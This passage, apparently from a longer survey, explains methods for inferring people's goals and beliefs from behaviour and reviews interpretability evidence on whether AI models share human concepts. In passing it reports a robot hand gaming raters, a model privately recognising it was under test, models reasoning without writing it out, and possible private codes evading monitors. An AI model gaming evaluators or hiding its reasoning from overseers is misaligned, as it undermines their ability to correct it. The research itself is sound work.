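Even if engineers could read every variable in an AI's model, they would still need to know which variables a person uses, and people seldom list them. Some researchers therefore try to infer a person's concepts and wants together from behaviour, in a single calculation.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward function, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, estimates the reward someone was pursuing from a record of what they did. This helps when nobody knows how to write the reward down, as with cleaning a table.

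Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting reward function had 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

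Let ζ be the recorded sequence of states and actions, *R* a possible reward function, and *T* the *dynamics*, the rules for how actions change the state. The method applies Bayes' rule:

P(*R* | ζ) = P(ζ | *R*, *T*) × P(*R*) / P(ζ)

P(ζ | *R*, *T*) is the probability that someone who wanted *R* and planned nearly perfectly using *T* would have acted this way. The standard method uses the AI's own *T*, which assumes the person knew everything the AI knows about the consequences of each action.

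Many utility functions can explain the same choices, even when an observer knows exactly what the chooser believes. Assuming the wrong *T* is worse, because it can make the right reward look unlikely. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian understands bike lanes might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

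### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate a person's beliefs first and their goal afterwards. Their method starts with the real dynamics and a record of the person's actions on tasks whose goals the researchers already know. It searches for the dynamics, written *T̃*, under which those actions would have been close to optimal. An AI can then use *T̃* to interpret the same person's actions when the goal is unknown.

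The search relies on a formula for how people choose:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is roughly the total reward the person expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, if the world follows *T̃*. The sum runs over all available actions *a*′. If one action has a *Q* of 2 and the only alternative has a *Q* of 1, the person takes the first about 73% of the time.

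One task isn't enough to identify the person's beliefs, because any behaviour could be explained by assuming the person thinks every action leads straight to the target. With several targets, the same false belief has to explain all of the person's attempts.

In one simulation, a user steered a dot towards 49 targets. The user believed that the arrow keys set the dot's velocity, but they set its acceleration, so the dot kept overshooting. The method correctly inferred this mistaken belief. In another simulation, the user mixed up the direction keys. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the user's reward, but the same algorithm found it once it was given the inferred beliefs. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first and then the rewards.

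Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers used their method to compare 100 random settings of the game's seven physics parameters, and found that the players' actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. For each key press, a software assistant estimated where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would take it there under the game's actual physics.

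Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without. They landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with it. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Nobody could check the players' beliefs directly, and the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped any player. The study is therefore better evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful than that they were correct.

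### Inferring both at once

Rane and colleagues consider people who leave details out of their plans to save effort. They call such a simplified picture of a task a *construal*. The inputs to their method are a map, the paths someone took through it, and a list of possible construals and rewards. The inference step gives a probability to every pair:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) = P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*) / P(ζ)

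Adding up the pairs that share a reward gives the output, the probability of each reward.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Some buildings in the city are unlocked, so anyone who knows this can cut through them. An AI watches Alice make three trips. On the first, both places are on the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the only way to a bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

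The following numbers are invented. Alice picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and if she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there. All four combinations of preference and knowledge start out equally likely.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of these trips | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
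| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 83% |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9% |

An AI that assumes Alice knows about the buildings uses only the top two rows. It gives fast food a probability of 0.081 / 0.09, or 90%, and will keep bringing her the wrong breakfast. An AI that uses all four rows gives the bakery a probability of about 83%. The first trip matters a great deal because, without it, an Alice who doesn't know about the buildings would behave the same way whichever place she preferred.

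Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an AI can lose by ignoring construals. They compare the total reward, on the real task, of the behaviour learned with and without them:

gap ≤ γ × |*R*|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁

Here γ discounts later rewards, |*R*|ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the biggest difference between the two models' predictions for any one action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. If the person's model puts 10% of the probability for one action on the wrong outcomes, the last term is 0.2 and the limit is 18. A small misunderstanding could therefore greatly reduce total reward, but 18 is only an upper limit and the actual loss may be much smaller.

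To see whether such losses occur, the researchers simulated people walking through three grids towards a pink or a yellow goal. Light blue squares, called notches, let walkers pass through blocks that otherwise looked solid. In the hard case, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, so reached pink in only one of the three grids. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method inferred the preference correctly. When the walker understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

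The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had understood notches and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, although each correlation is based on only four cases.

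Participants had read in the instructions that notches were easy to miss and that someone who missed them might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a possible misunderstanding to work out what someone wants. It doesn't show how they would think of the misunderstanding themselves, which is often harder.

### A goal that makes sense only to the user

People can also state their goals, but they choose their words to suit what they think the AI will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for tea. The user wants the good leaves, but the nearest are stale ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also describes a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it, takes down the good leaves and makes the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

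The method's inputs are the stated goal, the user's plan, the robot's own model, and the model that the user believes the robot has. The robot simulates the plan in the user's model and lists every fact that would be true at the end, such as "the tea is made", "the leaves are good" and "the robot used the ladder". The true goal must include what the user said and can't include anything outside this list:

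stated goal ⊆ true goal ⊆ facts true at the end of the user's plan

If the robot can bring about everything on the list by some other route, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user about one fact at a time. It considers a fact more likely to be part of the goal if that would explain the length of the user's plan. Fetching a ladder is a waste of effort if any tea will do, so the user probably cares about the leaves. Once the user says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can look for another way to reach the good leaves. It finally outputs either a plan that is certain to achieve the true goal or a report that no such plan exists.

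Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't work, because the user may never have imagined the alternatives. Few people would think to specify that the tea should contain water.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, with ten runs of each. The robot needed no questions in 13 of the problems. In one problem about a planetary rover, it asked an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55. It avoided very few questions in the block-stacking problems, asking 7.3 out of 8 in one case. The tests involved no human participants. The researchers simulated the user's mistaken model by deleting random conditions and effects from the robot's model, so the two models always described the same facts.

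In a follow-up paper, *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ask whether one reward function can be right in both models. A robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor confuses the two. In this set-up, rewards apply to actions and the robot takes no action after reaching an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor therefore sends the robot to the unsafe state.

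They conclude that the robot should infer which states the supervisor expects it to reach or avoid, and carry those expectations over to its own model. This works here because both models have a state for "safe". For the same reason, a reward for ending up in the safe state would also have worked, if the set-up had allowed one.

Later researchers have looked for better questions to ask. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) treats "bottleneck" states, which every route to the goal must pass through, as candidates for what the user left unsaid. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect some features of a task while demonstrating it. The robot requests further demonstrations that focus on those features, and weights the new demonstrations differently from the original ones when it estimates the reward. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026)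 tests whether large language models can spot the differences between a user's model and an agent's, and ask questions that reveal what the user wants. The language models receive both models as inputs, so someone must already have written down the user's concepts.

### Ratings from people who misunderstand what they see

Companies train many AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour, and a rater can be mistaken about what the system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. The AI would then learn that people like the hand to grasp the ball, rather than just be in front of it.

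They describe each outcome by a list of features. Let λ be how much of a feature is really present, ε how much of it the evaluator believes is present, and *R* how much the evaluator likes it. Summing over the features gives

true value = Σ λ × *R*

rating = Σ ε × *R*

If designers know the ratings and ε, they can often solve the second equation for *R* and use it in the first.

One of Lang and Forré's examples is a reviewer who rates computer code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working code is worth 5 points and a security flaw subtracts 20. The reviewer spots the flaw in one program and rates it −15, but misses the same flaw in another and rates it 5. An AI that assumes the reviewer saw both flaws will average the ratings to −5. If it has learned from other programs that working code is worth 5, it will infer a penalty of only 10 for the flaw. An AI that can identify which flaw the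 reviewer missed can instead subtract −15 from 5 to get the correct penalty of 20.

If the reviewer never notices a flaw, the ratings don't depend on how bad flaws are, so they fit any value assigned to flaws, even one that rewards adding them. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed were present. Evaluators can therefore miss some problems, but they have to recognise each kind at least some of the time.

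This is more hopeful than the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, in which evaluators who make learnable mistakes always end up with an AI that imitates them. The difference is that Lang and Forré's designers know what the mistakes are, which may be hard to find out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that evaluators also start with beliefs about the system they are judging, a source of error that oversight research has rarely examined.

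Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a full list of a person's features, but they prove that designers may not need one. Designers can use an AI's internal features instead, provided that a linear map from those features to the person's exists, even if nobody has found it. The map must work both for what is really there and for what the person believes is there. The ratings must also determine the value of everything that can happen, when described in terms of the AI's features.

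The proposal uses one network to represent what happened and a second to represent what the evaluator thinks happened. Designers use the evaluator's ratings to fit a simple reward formula to the second network's internal activity, then apply that formula to the first network. The second network is a human simulator in the ELK sense, but here it is used only to interpret the ratings.

Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal, and they call the second network its most speculative part. This network could be a copy of the first, instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. An instruction may change what a network outputs without changing what it represents, as the name "Bob" usually did in the earlier probing experiments. A network that reproduced the reviewer's words but still represented the flaw internally would lead to the same mistake as an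 AI assuming the reviewer had seen the flaw.

### Concepts that are not on the list

Apart from this proposal, the methods need someone to supply the possible concepts. Reddy and colleagues chose among 100 settings of a game's physics. Rane and colleagues used two construals they had written themselves, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. *Goal Alignment* assumes the robot already has the user's model. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) have a robot estimate what a human teammate believes about a household as both move around it. This is closer to everyday life, but the robot may be able to represent the teammate's belief even when that belief is false.

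A longer list would help only to a limited extent, because the candidates must also fit the AI's states. In Rane and colleagues' formula, *T* and *T̃* can differ on where an action leads, but both describe moves between the same squares of the same grid. *Expectation Alignment* allows the robot's states to be more detailed than the person's, as long as a function assigns each robot state to a human one. That function is the translation map φ, so the method needs as an input a map that an ontology mismatch makes hard to find.

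Suppose the patient from 1500 who wanted balanced humours asks for leeches only when ill. An AI using this approach could consider two possible goals, health and losing blood, and two possible beliefs, that bleeding cures illness and that it doesn't. The best explanation is that the patient wants health and believes bleeding cures illness. Wentworth's formula couldn't supply this sensible reading, but the AI reaches it only because someone included health among the possible goals. If a patient valued balanced humours for their own sake, the AI would still choose between health and losing blood.

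Alice's case shows how hard such an error can be to notice. Suppose she knows that the buildings are unlocked, but thinks of the courtyard behind them as somebody's home and doesn't want to intrude. The AI's map records only which squares a person can walk through, so the AI will give a probability of 92% to her not knowing about the buildings, and may send a robot through the courtyard to fetch her a pastry. Her behaviour doesn't reveal the error, because the leading explanation fits it well, giving her three trips a probability of 0.9. The AI also can't ask her about the real reason, because it has no variable for a home.

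Lang and Forré's proposal would avoid this error only if some linear combination of the network's features tracked whether a place is somebody's home. A network trained on human writing may well contain such a combination, but one trained only on maps of walkable squares probably wouldn't, and more ratings from Alice would not create it.

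## How far trained AI models share human concepts

Experiments can partly answer whether a network trained on human writing contains a variable for something like "somebody's home". Researchers can look inside trained networks for variables that people recognise, and by late 2026 they had found many more than earlier work suggested. They still disagree about whether networks share the concepts people care about most, and whether the overlap will last as AI becomes more capable.

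### Two expectations

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the idea that different minds will converge on much the same concepts if they learn to predict the same world. Wentworth expects it to be broadly true, and the theorem on natural latents is part of his case for it. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that advanced AI will cause human extinction, basically rejects it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of the difference between their forecasts to this disagreement and quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thoughts are not "built up from the same concepts you use".

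If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks most technical approaches to alignment fail. An AI couldn't reliably do what people mean, because it couldn't represent what they mean. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something that used fewer resources. Wentworth would then consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He adds that a total failure of translation is a simplification, and that a more realistic problem is a translation that exists but is so long in the AI's terms that people would have to specify it very precisely. He gives Yudkowsky's side roughly a 10% to 20% chance of being basically correct.

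Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than the passage Wentworth had quoted. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern what an agent can do, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He suggests, for example, that an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", only separate categories for how well each of seven methods works on a problem. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective. If so, finding that AIs share human concepts of electrons and dogs would be little evidence that they share the human concept of a good life.

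Another commenter gave a reason to expect human values in an AI's model anyway. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict which mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, an AI that predicts people would benefit from a variable for what those people are trying to achieve, including what they would want if they thought about it longer. The commenter expected the AI only to represent those values, not to adopt them. The argument is a good one for any AI that deals with people a lot.

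A third commenter pointed out that an AI with no human concepts, the most extreme version of the alien view, couldn't read human books. It would have to rediscover science by experiment, which is slow, and it would be poor at manipulating people. The more worrying case is therefore an AI that understands people well enough to use their science but draws the boundaries of some concepts differently.

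Powerful AIs could also converge with one another but not with humans, because they all find the same better way to model the world. Experiments that compare AI systems only with other AI systems can't distinguish this from the convergence between AIs and humans that Wentworth expects.

### Comparing models with one another

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that sufficiently powerful models approach a shared statistical picture of reality. The evidence comes from showing the same items to two models and measuring how similar each model's internal activity is for every pair of items. Their representations match if the same pairs are similar in both models, even when the underlying numbers are all different.

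Suppose one model represents an oak as (1, 0), a spruce as (0.8, 0.6) and a lorry as (−1, 0), and a second model represents them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). Each item has different coordinates in the two models, but the distances between items are the same because the second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees. This rotation is a simple translation map from the first model's representations to the second's.

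In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected the internal representations of about 1,700 vision models on eight sets of images and found groupings that people would recognise. In one model they examined closely, pictures of flowers from different image sets fell in the same region. One direction in the model's activity separated cats from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears. But models with similar content often had incompatible geometry, and even a different random starting point for training could cause this. Pandolfo and colleagues suggest that people's concepts stay aligned partly because people need to communicate, a pressure that a network trained for a single task doesn't face.

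Language models do learn from communication, so they might be expected to agree more. To compare them, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which is trained to rebuild a network's activity as a weighted combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers label each feature by reading the text that activates it. But two autoencoders can learn mostly different features even when only their random starting points differ, so a failure to match features between two models may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

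Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided this by training a single list of features for four language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each had about a billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. For a given piece of text, the encoder for model *m* produces a list of feature strengths, *a*ₘ. In half of the training steps, the method kept the features with the highest values of

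Σ *a*ₘ / ‖*a*ₘ‖

The sum runs over the four models. Dividing by ‖*a*ₘ‖, the overall size of each model's list, stops the model with the largest numbers from dominating the choice. In the other half, one model chosen at random selected the features alone. Each decoder then had to rebuild its own model's activity from that model's strengths, and also from the other models' strengths for the same features.

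The researchers measured the fraction of the variation in each model's activity that the features reproduced. Separate autoencoders averaged 0.831. The shared list scored 0.803, or 96.6% as much, when each model's own activity determined which features were used. It scored 0.749 when one model's features were used to rebuild another's activity. The strengths of the shared features also correlated across models 1.8 times as highly as those of features from separate autoencoders that were matched afterwards. Among the labels that passed a test of clarity, a single label for each shared feature worked about as well as labels written for each model separately.

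Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewarded features that worked for all four models. The result for labels is more impressive because the training didn't directly reward shared meanings. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list can be learned for these models, and they say the extent of platonic convergence is contested. Their score also gives little weight to rare concepts. A concept that appears in one piece of text in 10,000 would typically account for about 0.01% of the variation, so a method could miss it and still score well. Many concepts people would want an AI to get right, such as consent, may be rare in this sense.

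A larger limitation is that the comparison included no humans. All four models are neural networks of a similar design and probably learned from much of the same internet text. They could agree because the world has natural categories, because they copied the categories of the people who wrote the text, or because similar networks make similar mistakes. English labels partly connect the features to human concepts, but a label that fits the inputs that activate a feature may also fit inputs that don't.

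### Reading single neurons

A more direct way to look for human concepts is to examine what a network's individual neurons respond to. A *neuron* is a small unit that outputs a single number, its activation. Early studies found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to untangle the network with something like a sparse autoencoder before they could study it.

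*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most of the evidence for this picture was a mistake. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Both the tools and the models have changed since then. In an older image model, for example, improvements to the architecture raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to at least 99%.

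According to the essay, smaller versions of the image model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This kind of ontology mismatch is a difference in level of detail, which is comparatively easy to translate. But what a neuron detects can also broaden in ways that few people would predict. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain those letters. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

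Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. The second choice matters a good deal here because the person doing the audit supplies the category: a neuron has "one job" if that person can find a short description that covers its activations. The audit shows that people can usually follow what a neuron is doing, but not that the neuron groups things the way they do.

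Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such descriptions on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in ordinary language. A judge model that read only a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using its guesses about how strongly the neuron would respond to each word repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

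Distinguishing a passage that activates a neuron from random text is easier than finding a concept's boundary. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right. Most of the wrong picks might be near misses, such as passages about other ships instead of the *Titanic*, and these are the errors that matter when someone uses the neuron to define a goal.

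In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers of the network. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

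One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the model's output. It does this for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. People can understand the neuron because it helps the model produce a particular name, but they wouldn't classify an evangelist and a hacking tool as the same kind of thing. The grouping is useful for predicting text, so a neuron can be easy to understand without matching a human category.

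These results also need a comparison with networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods for explaining neural networks, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" that seemed to track human emotions, because they had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. Tests that remove or change neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's do, are less likely to mislead than a convincing list of examples, but Méloux and colleagues found similar problems even with causal methods.

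### Differences between AI and human categories

The best-known evidence that an AI can have concepts people lack comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human play. After four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, they were better at finding its moves in similar positions.

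This is encouraging for translation, because people could learn at least part of what AlphaZero knew. But the researchers had discarded any concept that the other network couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn. The grandmasters could also have learned to find the right moves without learning the concepts themselves. Chess also gives people and AlphaZero the same goal, so a new chess concept can be judged by whether it helps someone win. No equivalent test shows whether a new concept of happiness is the right one to act on.

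Direct comparisons have also found differences in ordinary categories. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. When shown a cat with elephant skin, people usually answered "cat", while standard image networks tended to answer "elephant". The networks had learned from photographs labelled by people, and they labelled ordinary photographs accurately, since shape and texture go together there, but they had tied the labels to texture more than shape. When the researchers retrained a network on pictures with misleading textures, it relied much more on shape, so better data can reduce a mismatch once someone has noticed it.

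In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with results from classic psychology experiments on how people categorise things. The models' broad categories matched people's fairly well, but the models were worse at reflecting how typical each member of a category seems to people. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. This difference could matter in borderline cases, because people often use typical examples to decide whether a word covers something unfamiliar.

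Language models are nevertheless much better placed than the image networks to learn human concepts. Human writing includes arguments about whether a plantation is a forest and whether a white lie is dishonest, so it provides evidence about difficult cases as well as easy ones. A model that predicts both sides of those arguments must represent a lot about how people use the words. But the objection to Ngo's proposal still applies, because a model could predict how people use a word without sharing their concept of it.

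### Turning activity into text

Some researchers now translate a network's activity straight into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's activity into a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the snapshot:

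activity → description in words → rebuilt activity

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. This setup resembles the reporter in the vault example, but it needs no human answers, so there are no mistaken labels to imitate.

The English descriptions of network activity became more informative during training on all three Claude models in the study. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. If a paragraph of English contains enough information to reconstruct much of a network's activity, that suggests human concepts cover much of what the network represents.

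However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Both halves start as copies of a model that already writes fluent English, so one would expect plausible prose anyway. The two halves could also come to use particular phrases as a private code, as a reporter could in the ELK contest. If the activity involved a concept with no English word, the method might describe it using the closest human concept, and readers would see no sign that anything was missing.

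Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how networks work, which has proven difficult. Turning a network's activity into text is more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which increases the need for these tools. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

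Model size alone could explain the difficulty behind these changes of plan, so they don't show that the models have alien concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The test removed the weakest activations until the models' prediction error rose by 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had found after removing about 92% of the activations they considered. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

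At ten words per neuron, a full description of the neurons the largest model used for a single token would run to nearly three million words. Even if every entry were a familiar human concept, nobody would be able to read the whole description. This fits Wentworth's more realistic worry, that a translation exists but is very long. A shorter summary might be enough for most purposes if it kept the part that mattered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing which neurons cause a particular output, which offers some hope of producing such a summary.

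### Agreement when an AI searches for extremes

Nearly all of these studies measure agreement on ordinary text and images. Like the average errors in the natural latents theorem, such measurements can hide rare cases that a search for the best plan would exploit. Suppose an AI's variable for "healthy forest" agrees with people's judgement on 999 out of every 1,000 plans. In the other case, the plan leads to plastic trees, which never turn brown and so score higher than any real forest. If the AI considers *n* independent plans and picks the one with the highest score, the probability that it picks plastic trees is

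1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Plans considered | Chance of plastic trees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The level of agreement is the same in every row, but the result also depends on where the disagreements fall. If the AI scored plastic trees lower than real ones, a longer search would do no harm. An overall figure such as 99.9% therefore can't show whether a concept is safe to optimise.

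Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. The descriptions therefore still worked outside the normal range, which is some evidence that human and AI concepts overlap. But the experiment started from the human description and showed that text matching it could produce a very strong response. An AI's search would start from the variable, and could find something that produces an equally strong response but doesn't fit the description.

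testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for studying networks' internals was the possibility of new behaviour in situations unlike the training data. It is also unclear how far results from open models apply to leading companies' systems, whose designs are not public.

A more informative experiment would be to have a program search without restrictions for the inputs that activate a variable most strongly, then ask people whether the human word still applies. This would work for forests and plastic trees if people could inspect the results closely. It would be less useful for a concept like happiness, because people are least sure whether the word applies in the strangest cases.

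## Definitions that do not assume a shared outcome space

A definition of alignment can refer to what the principal expects an act to do, or to how the principal would settle a case they had never considered, instead of comparing two utility functions over one set of outcomes. The earlier forest example shows how the seven main definitions of this kind differ. In that example, the AI could choose act *a*, which may save an old woodland, or act *b*, which is more likely to succeed but produces a plantation of identical spruces. The agency had no settled view on whether a plantation is a forest.

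### Judging by the principal's own beliefs

The agency could call an AI aligned if the AI does what the agency, given its own beliefs, would want it to do. Demski first called this "policy approval" and renamed it "policy alignment" in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Let *e* be everything the AI knows when it acts, and let *u* be the principal's utility function. A policy-aligned AI picks the action *x* with the highest value of

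Eᴾ[*u* | the AI does *x* when it knows *e*]

where Eᴾ is an average that uses the principal's probabilities. The main rival, *value learning*, keeps *u* but uses the AI's probabilities:

Eᴬ[*u* | the AI does *x* when it knows *e*]

Demski compares the two formulas for a human and an AI with the same set of outcomes, where both make sense. If the sets differ, only the first formula makes sense, because *u* is not defined on the AI's outcomes.

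Demski argues that value learning can go wrong even if the AI knows *u* perfectly. Suppose the AI is confident that a plan will turn out well, people expect a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned AI doesn't, because people wouldn't want it to.

Extra knowledge can also lead an AI to a worse result. In another of Demski's examples, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take half, and $10 if it expects the AI to take everything. The AI's memory includes a proof of what the predictor did, so a value learner sees no reason to leave half behind. It takes everything and gets $10. To someone who hasn't read the proof, an AI that takes half looks better, because it would get $500.

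Policy alignment also doesn't require the AI to separate a person's beliefs from their values, which can't be done from choices alone. Demski describes an agent that seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think a loveless universe is extremely unlikely, or it may not care what happens in one. In both cases it would make the same choices and want the same things from a helper.

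One objection is that an AI's beliefs may be much better than a person's. A commenter thought that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner doesn't know this and would object. Demski replied that this depends on how much the owner trusts the AI. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, the owner should want the AI to buy one if they expect its claims to know the numbers to be right more than twice in a million times. An owner who trusts the AI less than that has a good reason to object, since a deluded AI would also buy the ticket. Similarly, a policy-aligned AI can rely on a forecasting program that people trust more than they trust themselves.

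Demski accepts that, on this view, an AI with perfectly accurate beliefs would still not be aligned if people had no grounds for thinking them accurate. He has since added that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not whatever beliefs it can extract from their behaviour or brains.

In the forest example, the agency can judge act *b* without a translation map, but its judgement depends on how the AI describes the act. If the AI calls it "planting trees", the agency will expect a forest and approve. If the AI mentions rows of a single species, the agency may refuse. Demski recognises that an AI's data and plans may be too large or too strange for a person to consider, so the AI would need to summarise them. He finds it unclear what would make a summary correct. The agency therefore still has a translation problem, but it now concerns descriptions of actions instead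 of outcomes. This problem may be easier, because the agency can ask for more detail.

### Making the translation part of the definition

Another option is to define alignment only relative to a translation map, just as speed is defined only relative to a reference frame. An AI is aligned relative to φ if it ranks its acts by the expected value of *u*∘φ. Whether an AI that prefers act *b* is aligned still depends on whether φ counts plantations as forest, but anyone who calls the AI aligned has to specify φ, which at least makes the assumption explicit.

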